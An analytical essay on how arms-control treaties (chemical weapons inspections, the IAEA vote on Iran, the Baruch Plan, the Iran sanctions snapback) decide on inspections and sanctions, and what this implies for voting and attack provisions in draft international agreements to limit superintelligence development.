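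The OPCW continues to train for challenge inspections. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practised in Slovakia with real chemical agents. But 51 of the 193 members had not named the points of entry that inspectors would use, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies. These gaps might delay a real inspection beyond the treaty's timetable, but they seem unlikely to be the reason governments have not requested one.

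Fear of making a false accusation is a more plausible reason. The accuser has to set out the information behind its suspicion, every member receives the final report, and the Council then considers whether the request was an abuse and whether the accuser should pay. A guilty state may also have several days to clean up. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a site is illegal, and inspectors would find proof in half of such cases:

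No proof found: 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6, or 60%

Site illegal even though they found no proof: 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 67%

More often than not, the accuser would find nothing, and the rival could claim to be innocent even though it was probably guilty.

Governments may also fear retaliation, since the accused state can demand an inspection in return. Cuba, for instance, has accused the United States of violating the treaty at Guantánamo Bay. A state with many military laboratories and a large chemical industry has more to lose from repeated inspections.

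States with good intelligence may see little need for inspectors. In July 2025, Dutch and German intelligence agencies said they had evidence of Russia's growing use of chemical weapons in Ukraine, including the choking agent chloropicrin, and called for tougher sanctions, according to a press digest by IDSA (2025), an Indian defence institute. In Syria, an American-led coalition went much further and launched air strikes on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead, and questions its choice of one target. An inspection might have taken somewhat longer than a week, but the coalition could still have bombed the site afterwards if inspectors had confirmed the suspicion.

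The best-documented alternatives are quieter ways for members to raise a concern. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Britain and Ukraine. In Ukraine, three technical assistance missions confirmed that samples contained riot-control agents, which the treaty forbids as a method of warfare, according to LB.ua's *Росія понад 12,5 тисячі разів застосовувала боєприпаси з хімічними речовинами* (2026). A country that has been attacked can invite inspectors onto its own territory, so it doesn't need the right to enter another country's.

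Members can also ask the Council to obtain an explanation from another state, which then has ten days to reply. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that France joined other states in such a request on 5 March 2026 and followed it with another note on 4 May, 60 days later. After 60 days, the treaty lets a dissatisfied state ask for a special session of all members. By then, the allies in the earlier example would have used up their 51 days for deliberation.

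Quiet channels best explain the record where the evidence is on the victim's own territory. They explain less about secret production sites, which outsiders have a right to enter only through a challenge inspection. Fear of being wrong or of retaliation probably matters more there. A secret training run is like a production site because it leaves no victim who can invite inspectors in. Draft AI treaties also provide for challenge inspections, but a reverse vote would not help if no government wanted to make the first accusation. The oil-sharing treaty avoided this problem by having its permanent staff make the finding. An AI coalition could likewise require its technical staff to request an inspection whenever the evidence met an agreed standard, although members might then pressure the staff.

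### The vote on Iran, 12 June 2025

The 35-member Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decides whether a state has broken its inspection agreement. On 31 May 2025 the agency sent members a critical report on Iran, and its head warned that inspectors could not determine whether the country's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several sites, according to the Kyabram Free Press article *Big step as Iran found in breach of nuclear obligations*.

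Nineteen members voted for the resolution, which the United States, Britain, France and Germany had submitted. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 members abstained. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports that Paraguay and Venezuela did not vote. The test-ban treaty requires votes from 30 of 51 members, or 59 per cent. If the Board had needed the same share of all its members, the resolution would have required 21 votes and failed.

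Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States later joined in. The resolution had not authorised the attacks. Reporting Iran to the UN Security Council required a separate vote, which the Board took only in September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions (The Express Tribune, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*).

The dates don't establish that the finding caused the attack. UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying nuclear safeguards* (2025), which reported the vote, already mentioned American-Iranian talks planned for that Saturday and rumours of an impending Israeli attack. A bombing campaign takes much longer than a day to prepare, so Israel had almost certainly done most of the planning before the Board voted. The finding may have influenced the date or made the attack easier to defend, or Israel may have been ready to strike whatever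 the result.

The vote also does not show that 19 governments supported bombing. They had endorsed a finding about undeclared material and poor cooperation, not a finding that Iran was building a weapon, and they had no control over what Israel did the next day. In an AI coalition, an ally could likewise justify a strike by citing the vote of a member that had voted only on the facts. The coalition could make members promise not to attack alone for a fixed period after a finding, but it could not bind a state outside the agreement, and a member that thought time was running out might break the promise.

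The attack also made the facts harder to establish. In June 2026 the Board was still calling on Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. By September, Iran had not allowed the IAEA back into the bombed facilities.

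## Getting round the Security Council veto, from the Baruch Plan to the Iran snapback

The IAEA's board can find a state in breach by a majority vote, but only the UN Security Council can oblige every country to impose sanctions. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it. A permanent member can therefore protect itself or any other state. In 1946 the United States tried and failed to abolish the veto for violations of atomic controls. In 2015 the Council kept the veto but arranged for a future vote on Iran to be about keeping sanctions lifted, so that a veto would bring them back.

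### Punishment without a veto in 1946

Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, presented his government's plan on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the controls were working and penalties for violations were in place. Baruch added the penalties, but most of the plan came from a March 1946 government report, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had largely shaped, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

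His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five offences: possessing or using a bomb illegally, possessing or separating bomb material, seizing one of the authority's plants, wilfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. Baruch named no penalties, but he wanted the treaty to fix them in advance and make them as immediate and certain as possible. He suggested that individuals could also be punished, as at the Nuremberg trials.

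The UN Charter allowed the Council to punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed. Baruch asked for an exception for atomic energy alone: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He did not say what majority would decide instead.

He justified the exception by the shortage of time. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Baruch thought this "all too short for extended discussion". He also expected violations to be easy to recognise, because only the authority could lawfully do dangerous work, so anyone else seen doing it would clearly be breaking the rules. An AI coalition would have less time, since the training run in the earlier example lasts only 145 days. Violations would also be harder to recognise, unless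 the coalition banned large data centres altogether.

Delegates applauded the speech, but many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported. Within a week Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, made a counter-proposal. He wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow. This reversed the American sequence, in which the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls worked.

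On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan. Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which leans towards the Soviet side, explains that the authority would have decided by majority vote without answering to the Security Council, and that the United States could count on the majority. The United States probably did have a majority, since the commission approved the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

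American officials disagreed about whether the clause was worth including. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, thought that seriously punishing a great power meant going to war with it. Other countries would have to decide whether to fight under any voting rule, so in his view the clause only gave the Soviet Union a reason to reject the treaty. Baruch believed that a treaty without certain punishment would reassure nobody.

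Acheson's argument is convincing when the violator is a great power. It is weaker when a permanent member is protecting a smaller state, because without the veto a majority could impose sanctions that the protector would otherwise block and that fall well short of war. Abolishing vetoes would therefore do little to help an AI coalition stop a nuclear-armed rival, but it could matter a good deal against a project in a country that one of the members wanted to protect.

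The Soviet Union might have rejected even a version of the plan that kept the veto. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. In any case, the commission's proposals went on to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could still veto them.

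### How Resolution 2231 turned the veto round

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and accept closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to this deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. The Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but under the ordinary rules Russia or China could have vetoed that.

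The solution was a procedure called the snapback. The Council adopted it unanimously as part of Resolution 2231, which United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) prints in full. It has four steps:

1. A state that is a participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another. This starts a 30-day clock.
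2. If no Council member proposes a resolution to continue the relief within 10 days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on it before the 30 days are over.
4. If the resolution fails, the provisions of six earlier resolutions, including the sanctions, apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The state that gave notice can stop the process by telling the Council that the problem has been resolved. To give notice, a state only has to believe that Iran broke the deal, and nobody has to establish that it did. The Council expressed only an "intention" to consider the views of the states involved and of an advisory board.

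The number of votes required is the same as for new sanctions. Only the question has changed.

| | New sanctions | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| Question before the Council | Should sanctions begin? | Should relief continue? |
| Needed for a "yes" | Nine votes and no veto | Nine votes and no veto |
| Result if the resolution fails | No sanctions | The old sanctions return |
| What one permanent member can do | Prevent sanctions | Force sanctions to return |

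In 2015 all five permanent members were participants in the deal, so any one of them could give notice, veto the resolution to continue sanctions relief, and bring the sanctions back alone. The others could not prevent this. Germany could also give notice, but it had no veto. It needed either a permanent member to veto the resolution or seven Council members to withhold their support, which would leave only eight of the nine votes required to pass it.

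The change moves the five permanent members from one end of the earlier error table, where all five must agree and they miss most real violations, to the other, where any one of them can force sanctions and they often punish an innocent state. The table's figures would not hold exactly, because real governments judge Iran partly by their relations with it, but the errors would still shift in the same direction.

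The restored sanctions are hard to lift, although the ability to lift sanctions is supposed to make such errors tolerable. When the old provisions return, most of Resolution 2231's own measures end, so lifting the sanctions again would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. A permanent member that restored them by mistake, or out of hostility, could keep them in place indefinitely.

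Russia and China probably found the snapback easier to accept because it could only restore sanctions they had already voted for, and the whole arrangement was due to end after ten years. Without a snapback, there might also have been no deal and no sanctions relief for Iran. Neither country agreed to give up its veto in general, and the resolution states that the deal's provisions set no precedent for any other state.

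It also contains a smaller reverse vote. A commission of the deal's participants could recommend approving particular nuclear sales to Iran, and each recommendation stood unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. One permanent member could thus protect a sale by vetoing the rejection. A reverse vote could speed up trade with Iran or cut it off, depending on what was put to the vote.

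### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. On 20 August 2020 it gave the Council notice under Resolution 2231, claiming that it was still a participant for this purpose.

The United States set out its legal case in a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated. The resolution names the United States among the "JCPOA participants", and American lawyers read this as a fixed list. They argued that the deal was a non-binding political arrangement, so leaving it could not change rights that a Council resolution had granted. Other governments read "participant" in its ordinary sense, as a state that takes part.

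Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected, including Britain, France and Germany. The Council's president declined to put a resolution to a vote. The United States announced in September that the sanctions were back, but hardly any other government applied them. The next American administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

A valid notice would restore the sanctions after 30 days, whether or not the Council voted. But other governments had to judge the notice's validity when deciding whether to stop trading with Iran, and they concluded that the United States had no right to give it. The resolution did not say whether a state that left the deal kept its right to give notice. The founders of an AI coalition could close that gap by stating what happens to the right when a member withdraws or breaks the rules, and by naming someone to settle disputes over it before the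 countdown starts. Otherwise, the most aggressive member could claim to have triggered sanctions, and the others would have to either enforce a decision they rejected or weaken the mechanism by ignoring it.

### The European notice of 2025

Britain, France and Germany had never left the deal. On 28 August 2025 they notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. *Iran* (2025), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, sets out their evidence. Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. Several hundred kilograms of it were close to weapons grade and had been unaccounted for since June, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites after the IAEA board had found Iran non-compliant. Iran was also running thousands of advanced centrifuges and had cut back the IAEA's monitoring.

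Russia, China and Iran replied on 2 September that the notice was "null and void". They argued that the Europeans had sided with the United States after it left the deal, had kept some of their own sanctions on Iran, and had not exhausted the available remedies before going to the Council. Unlike the United States, the three European states had not left the deal, so the objection was now to their conduct rather than their membership. A clear list of who may give notice would have helped in 2020, but it would not have prevented this objection.

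South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, proposed the required resolution on 8 September and then waited, because negotiations were continuing. Two days later the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, announced an agreement with Iran on how to resume inspections. The agreement did not satisfy the Europeans, because it set Iran no deadlines and nobody could check before the 30 days ended that Iran was carrying it out.

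The Council voted on South Korea's draft on 19 September. On 26 September it voted on a Russian and Chinese alternative that would have extended the deal by six months. Both drafts failed by the same count.

| Position | Council members in both votes |
|---|---|
| For continued relief (4) | Algeria, China, Pakistan, Russia |
| Against (9) | Britain, Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, United States |
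| Abstained (2) | Guyana, South Korea |

Each resolution was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. The snapback still made a difference. If the nine opponents had proposed new sanctions in the ordinary way, they would have had the nine votes they needed, but Russia or China would have vetoed the proposal.

The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, the evening of the 27th in New York. They include an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and an asset freeze. The Council had only declined to continue the relief from sanctions. It had not determined that Iran was in significant non-performance, although JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) reported that it had. Some of the nine governments may have been surer than others that Iran was cheating.

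The ten-year limit strongly influenced the timing. Resolution 2231, and with it the right to restore the sanctions, was due to expire on 18 October 2025 unless the sanctions had already returned by then. A notice still running on that date would not have stopped the expiry, so the Europeans had to give their 30 days' notice by about 17 September or lose the mechanism for good. They had offered Iran a short extension in return for access for inspectors, talks with the United States and an account of its uranium, but Iran did not accept.

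On 24 August, four days before the notice, Russia circulated a draft resolution that would have extended the deal for six months and barred the Council from considering the deal's implementation in the meantime. Several members objected that the bar would prevent the Europeans from using the snapback at all, and Russia and China later removed the clause.

Reluctant states may sign only if the trigger has an expiry date. But an expiry date pushes the side that holds the trigger to use it while talks are still under way, and gives the other side a reason to stall. A coalition could reduce this pressure with one sentence in its treaty, providing that a notice given before the expiry date stays in effect until the notice period ends, even if that period ends after the expiry date. Under such a rule, the Europeans would have had another month to see whether Grossi's agreement worked.

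### A year of sanctions without monitors

RFE/RL (2025) reported that after the second vote Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, denied that the snapback had happened or ever would. It also quoted Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran specialist at a Washington think tank, as saying he would judge the snapback by whether Western governments could recreate a panel of experts to help with enforcement. Those governments were unable to recreate the panel.

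The old resolutions had created a committee of all fifteen Council members to oversee the sanctions and a panel of independent experts to report violations to the Council. The snapback formally revived both, but the Council has to agree on the panel's members by consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). In April 2026 Russia and China rejected the eight candidates UN staff had proposed, according to *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (The National, 2026). The committee also had no chair, so it could not do any work.

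The two countries justify this by arguing that the European notice was invalid, so Resolution 2231 expired as planned on 18 October 2025, the sanctions ended permanently and the Iranian nuclear issue left the Council's agenda. The Western governments reply that the notice was valid and that only the parts of the resolution suspending the sanctions have lapsed. No court has ruled on the question, and each side acts on its own reading.

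The dispute has held up other business too. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), members did not agree on who would chair any of the Council's subsidiary bodies in 2026 because they could not agree about the Iran committee. In March the United States, then president of the Council, tried to schedule a briefing on the committee's work, and Russia and China blocked the whole month's programme.

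The briefing still took place on 12 March, because a meeting's agenda is a procedural matter and the veto does not apply to it. The Council adopted the agenda by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. On 17 September the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate, which was about to run out. The vote was again 11 to 2 with the same abstentions, but the veto does apply to matters of substance, so the resolution failed. On 27 October the Council discussed Iran again after another agenda vote of 11 to 2, reported in News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Western governments could keep holding meetings about the sanctions, but the UN had no experts to monitor them.

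The weakness lay in the 2015 design, which made sanctions return by default, so that a veto could not stop them, but kept the ordinary rules for everything needed to supervise them: appointing a chair, choosing experts and renewing the panel. The committee has no expiry date, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes, but the panel needs regular renewal, which can be vetoed each time. An AI coalition that adopted a snapback would need supervision to continue by default too. For example, its inspectors could stay in office until a majority removed them, and its technical staff could take over the chair whenever members failed to agree on one.

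For now, enforcement depends on individual governments. Britain insists that the sanctions bind every UN member, and has accused Russia of helping Iran evade them and of using Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine. France said after the September veto that it would study how to ensure enforcement. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions a possible monitoring team of France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Willing governments formed a similar team for North Korea after Russia ended the UN's monitoring there in March 2024. An Iran team could publish evidence, but Russia and China would have no more reason to accept its reports than they had to accept the snapback.

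The sanctions have not secured Iran's compliance. Grossi told the Council on 27 October 2026 that the IAEA still could not verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and that its inspectors were working only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran in February, five months after the sanctions returned.

This record does not show how well UN sanctions would have worked with proper enforcement. The inspectors had left by the end of June 2025, before anyone gave notice, because of the earlier bombing. American sanctions had been hurting Iran's economy for years, so the UN measures may have added little, and the war interrupted whatever effect they might have had. Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat a return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the deal. By 2025 it was already ignoring many of the limits, so this threat was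 much weaker. The same threat from a state that was still mostly complying could make members hesitate to use a snapback, since they might lose the inspections they had.

### Thirty days in an AI crisis

A coalition could copy the basic idea for chip exports. It would adopt a full embargo when it was founded, suspend it for every state that accepted the rules, and let the suspension lapse after a valid notice unless members voted to continue it. Governments would write the export regulations before a crisis, which would avoid much of the delay that followed the oil-sharing countries' quick agreement in 2026.

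A 30-day wait between notice and embargo would often be too long. In the earlier example, detection takes 60 days and attribution 20, so a member could give notice on day 80. The embargo would begin on day 110, leaving 35 days of a 145-day run to persuade the rival to stop. That seems too short, since Iran had not given way after a year and an embargo hardly affects chips that the rival has already installed. A 72-day run would end eight days before a member could give notice. The coalition would have to use the embargo mainly as a threat against the rival's next project, or start it while the data centre was still under construction.

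A shorter clock would help only a little with this and would leave less time to catch a mistake. If any one of five members could force the embargo, there would be false alarms in 67 per cent of harmless cases, according to the earlier table. Requiring two members to give notice reduces this to 26 per cent and still misses less than 1 per cent of dangerous projects. The coalition could also make the embargo expire after a few months unless a majority renewed it. A single member could then not keep a mistaken embargo in place the way a permanent member of the Security Council can.

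Applying the snapback to sabotage or air strikes would be much more dangerous. With Iran, the Council was restoring measures it had already imposed and whose effects it knew. Each strike would be new, and one or two governments could commit the rest to it. The waiting period would also work against the coalition. With sanctions, 30 days' notice gives the accused state a chance to make an offer, as Iran did through its agreement with the IAEA. A state that knew its data centre would be bombed in 30 days could use the time to copy its model to a place the coalition had not found.

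## What the draft AI agreements say about who may act

Two draft agreements on superintelligence avoid the problem of advance notice by letting any member attack a forbidden project on its own judgement and explain itself afterwards. Both also set up a council, which must approve surprise inspections but doesn't have to approve attacks. In one of the drafts, a single objection blocks a surprise inspection, so a government that kept to that agreement could find it easier to bomb a data centre than to get inspectors into it.

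*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), one of the first attempts to put such an agreement into treaty language, proposed a moratorium on AI development above a set amount of computing power. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Two months later, four MIRI researchers, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), published a similar text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Soares gave them feedback, and much of the wording is the same, but the two drafts differ sharply over who decides.

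Both drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. The largest published estimate for a single model, 5 × 10²⁶, is 500 times the general limit, so every leading developer would have to stop training at its present scale. Members must also move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips to a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips would need about two years to complete a forbidden run, even on optimistic assumptions about their speed. A serious violation would therefore usually begin when somebody assembles undeclared chips, which is close to the line proposed in MIRI's earlier essay on MAIM.

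### A council of fifteen and a council of two

The book's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency, overseen by an Executive Council of 15 governments. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the parties to the treaty elect the other ten for two-year terms. Each member has one vote and none has a veto. A challenge inspection requires eight votes, a majority of the Council. An accused country with a seat can vote, but it can't block the inspection alone. Exemptions from the training limits require a two-thirds majority.

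The agency's Director-General can change the training limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. *Article III* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the Council 24 hours to seek consensus on such a change. If there is still no consensus, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough.

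MIRI's council starts with only the United States and China. It can admit others later, but all its "proactive" decisions, including the approval of challenge inspections, need consensus. Each member can also veto decisions by the agreement's technical staff, the Coalition Technical Body. The head of that body has the same 30-day emergency power, but either government can stop a change made under it from continuing. On a strict reading of the veto clause, either government could cancel the change on the first day. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement keeps the unanimity rule and suggests that the two countries may remain the only members.

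| Decision | Book's treaty | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a suspected site | 8 of 15 council members | The United States and China together |
| Find that a party broke the rules | A majority of the council | The United States and China together |
| Tighten the training limits for 30 days | The Director-General | The Director-General, perhaps subject to a veto |
| Attack a forbidden project | Any one party | Any one party |
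| Find that an attack was unjustified | A majority of the council | The United States and China together |

The drafts also have opposite defaults for medium-sized training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, which require permission. Under the book's treaty, a run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. Under MIRI's agreement, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing before it starts. Requiring both countries to agree makes declared sites safer, because either inspector can stop a run, but it protects suspects at undeclared sites, because either government can block an inspection.

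In its notes, MIRI names the chemical weapons treaty as the model for challenge inspections. Under that treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. MIRI's agreement instead requires every council member to approve an inspection, including the accused if it is the United States or China. MIRI does not explain the change in its notes on the article. Scher and colleagues also say their council emulates the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but that board decides by vote. If the IAEA board had needed consensus in June 2025, it could not have found Iran in non-compliance, because Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against.

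In other respects the drafts are stricter than the chemical treaty. A party must let inspectors into the suspected site within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection. During that time officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, which would make it harder for an employee to drive away with a model's weights. A party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, whereas the chemical treaty allows ten.

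However, both drafts require the inspected country to approve the inspectors. The technical staff are supposed to keep lists of acceptable inspectors, so approval need not cause delay, but a country that rejected every name would have another way to refuse an inspection. Also, no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. That is probably plenty for large data centres, but far too few if hundreds of small ones are under suspicion.

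### Permission to attack

Both drafts have nearly identical articles on Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may take these actions if there is "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is pursuing or about to pursue superintelligence in violation of the limits. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations".

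The party that wants to attack decides whether these conditions hold. The exception for urgent cases has the same weakness as NATO's Athens guidelines, which required consultation only if time permitted. The attacker must publicly state what it is targeting and when it will stop, but it can delay the statement for security reasons.

Both drafts presume that unauthorised AI development above the training limits aims at superintelligence, so a government may not need separate evidence of what the developer intends. If it could show that an unauthorised run had passed 10²⁴ operations, it would meet this part of the test even if the model was meant to forecast the weather.

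This presumption makes the Director-General's emergency power more important, because one official could turn a permitted run into a violation overnight by lowering a limit, and any party could then consider the data centre a target. An attack would still have to be necessary and a last resort, and the developer could avoid it by stopping the run. But the emergency clause provides no grace period for runs already under way, so a sensible amendment would give developers a few days to comply before anyone could use force.

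Neither draft has a procedure for deciding on a joint attack. The council can call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, but nobody has to carry them out. Parties do promise to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against projects in countries outside the agreement. A reluctant member could therefore stand aside, as Greece did over Kosovo, though it is unclear whether closing its airspace to the attackers would count as impeding them.

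Rough figures show how differently the drafts treat inspections and attacks. Suppose five parties have the means to attack and, as in the earlier example, every government reads the evidence correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| Who must see danger | Harmless projects affected | Dangerous projects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five parties able to attack | 67% | 0.03% |
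| 8 of 15 council members, to inspect | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Both members of a two-member council, to inspect | 4% | 36% |

On these numbers, a harmless data centre is far more likely to be bombed than inspected. The real gap should be much smaller, and may well be reversed, because governments would surely want better evidence for a strike than for an inspection, though the voting rules don't require it. The 36 per cent is also too optimistic if the dangerous site belongs to a council member, which would presumably vote to protect itself.

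Suppose Chinese intelligence reports an undeclared American data centre. Under MIRI's agreement, China can demand an explanation within five days and ask for an inspection, which the United States can refuse. China can then accept the refusal, impose sanctions or attack. The refusal would prove little, because the United States might be protecting an unrelated military secret, but China might still treat it as further evidence of guilt.

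If the site is in a country outside the agreement, the council can call for an inspection, but the country is not obliged to admit anyone. The permission to attack still applies there.

### Reviewing an attack afterwards

In both drafts, the council reviews every Protective Action. Under the book's treaty, an attacker with a council seat can vote on its own case, but the other members can outvote it. MIRI's Article III makes no exception to its consensus rule for a member whose conduct is under review. If the United States attacked a Chinese site, the United States could block a finding that the attack was unjustified, and China could block the opposite finding. A lawyer might argue that a review doesn't need consensus because it is not a "proactive" decision, but the agreement provides no other voting rule for it.

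MIRI describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. The United States and China, its two founding members, could play that role in a dispute involving a smaller country, but hardly in one between themselves. A smaller country that launched an attack would also have less protection than they do, because the two could agree to find against it.

The rules for ending an attack have a similar gap. An attack must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased. Under MIRI's agreement, an attacker on the council could block that certification by withholding its consent or vetoing the technical staff's decision, and so continue the attack after the threat had passed. It would still have to stop once the destruction or surrender of the chips was verified.

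Parties promise not to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions. This could help if everyone accepted that the attack was justified, but a country that has just lost a data centre is likely to say that the evidence was poor or the attack excessive. If that country and the attacker are the council's only two members, no one can settle the dispute. If the council finds an attack unjustified, the listed remedies are those for breaking the AI rules, such as extra monitoring, surrender of AI hardware and sanctions, and they do not include compensation.

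Two changes would remove much of this problem. The agreement could deny the accused party a vote on inspections, as the chemical treaty does. In a council of two, the accuser would then decide alone, so the United States and China could each inspect the other on demand, up to the annual limit of 20. The agreement could also require a party to request access before attacking a site in another member's territory, and permit an attack only if the owner refused or the inspectors found a violation. A refusal would be clear within about a day. That delay would be acceptable in all but the shortest training runs, though the owner could use it to copy the model elsewhere.

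### The drafters' reasons

Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for the council of two. They think an AI agreement can't work without the United States and China, which lead the field, and has to accommodate both countries' interests. They also want the coalition to be able to change its limits without needing many governments to agree. Other powerful states could negotiate for a seat. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might follow the agreement without signing it, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

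They also expect each of the two governments to trust its own intelligence more than it trusts any international body. Under the agreement, each government runs its own verification effort, and the technical staff must tell both governments everything they learn. If an inspection were blocked, the other side would still have these sources of information. That is a reasonable answer for declared sites, where inspectors are already present, but it is much less reassuring for hidden sites, because challenge inspections exist for the cases that intelligence can't settle from outside.

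On attacks, they argue mainly that states will defend themselves whatever an agreement allows. They prefer to write permission to attack into the agreement, partly because they think a clear threat deters better and partly because the text can then impose conditions. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it failed to comply with UN weapons inspectors.

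These cases support the claim that states act without permission, but we can't tell from them whether written permission would make attacks rarer or more careful. Iraq is also an awkward example for MIRI's voting rule, because inspectors were in the country and had run into difficulties before the bombing, whereas under MIRI's agreement a council member could keep inspectors out from the start.

The drafters hope that short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for the council's ruling before attacking. But the deadlines apply to the accused government, and the council has no deadline for deciding a dispute. If the accused government took the full five days to explain itself, the council took one day to approve an inspection and the inspectors needed another day to get in, they would arrive on day seven. They would be there before a 13-day run finished, if it was noticed at the start,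 but a run of 10²⁴ operations on 10,000 chips would have ended within three days. A party can save the five days by skipping the complaint and asking for an inspection directly.

The legal basis is also doubtful. Both drafts rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so the drafts extend that right to cover pre-emptive action, on the grounds of the threat's scale and speed. Parties can agree among themselves not to object, but a country that never joined could still treat the strike as aggression.

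Rendall and colleagues have a more basic doubt about such agreements, which is whether anyone could verify them and, if so, whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. Even then, they expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Because of this danger, the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose also restricts research into more efficient AI methods. If that restriction failed, the coalition would have to keep lowering its limits. More sites would then fall under suspicion, and any party could act against them.

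### A coalition of middle powers

MIRI's plan depends on the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity, but these two may disagree. The AI safety organisations ControlAI (Miotti's own) and Conjecture have therefore proposed an agreement that middle powers could start without either country. Middle powers here are countries that have some economic or diplomatic weight but cannot compete seriously in a race to superintelligence.

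The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The drafters chose these figures so that the group could put real pressure on a superpower without needing one as a founder. Countries could sign before then without provoking anyone or paying for sanctions too weak to work. By rough current figures, the European Union and India together would pass both thresholds. The European Union, Britain, Japan and Canada would have more than enough output but less than half the required population, so a coalition of rich countries would need at least one very populous partner.

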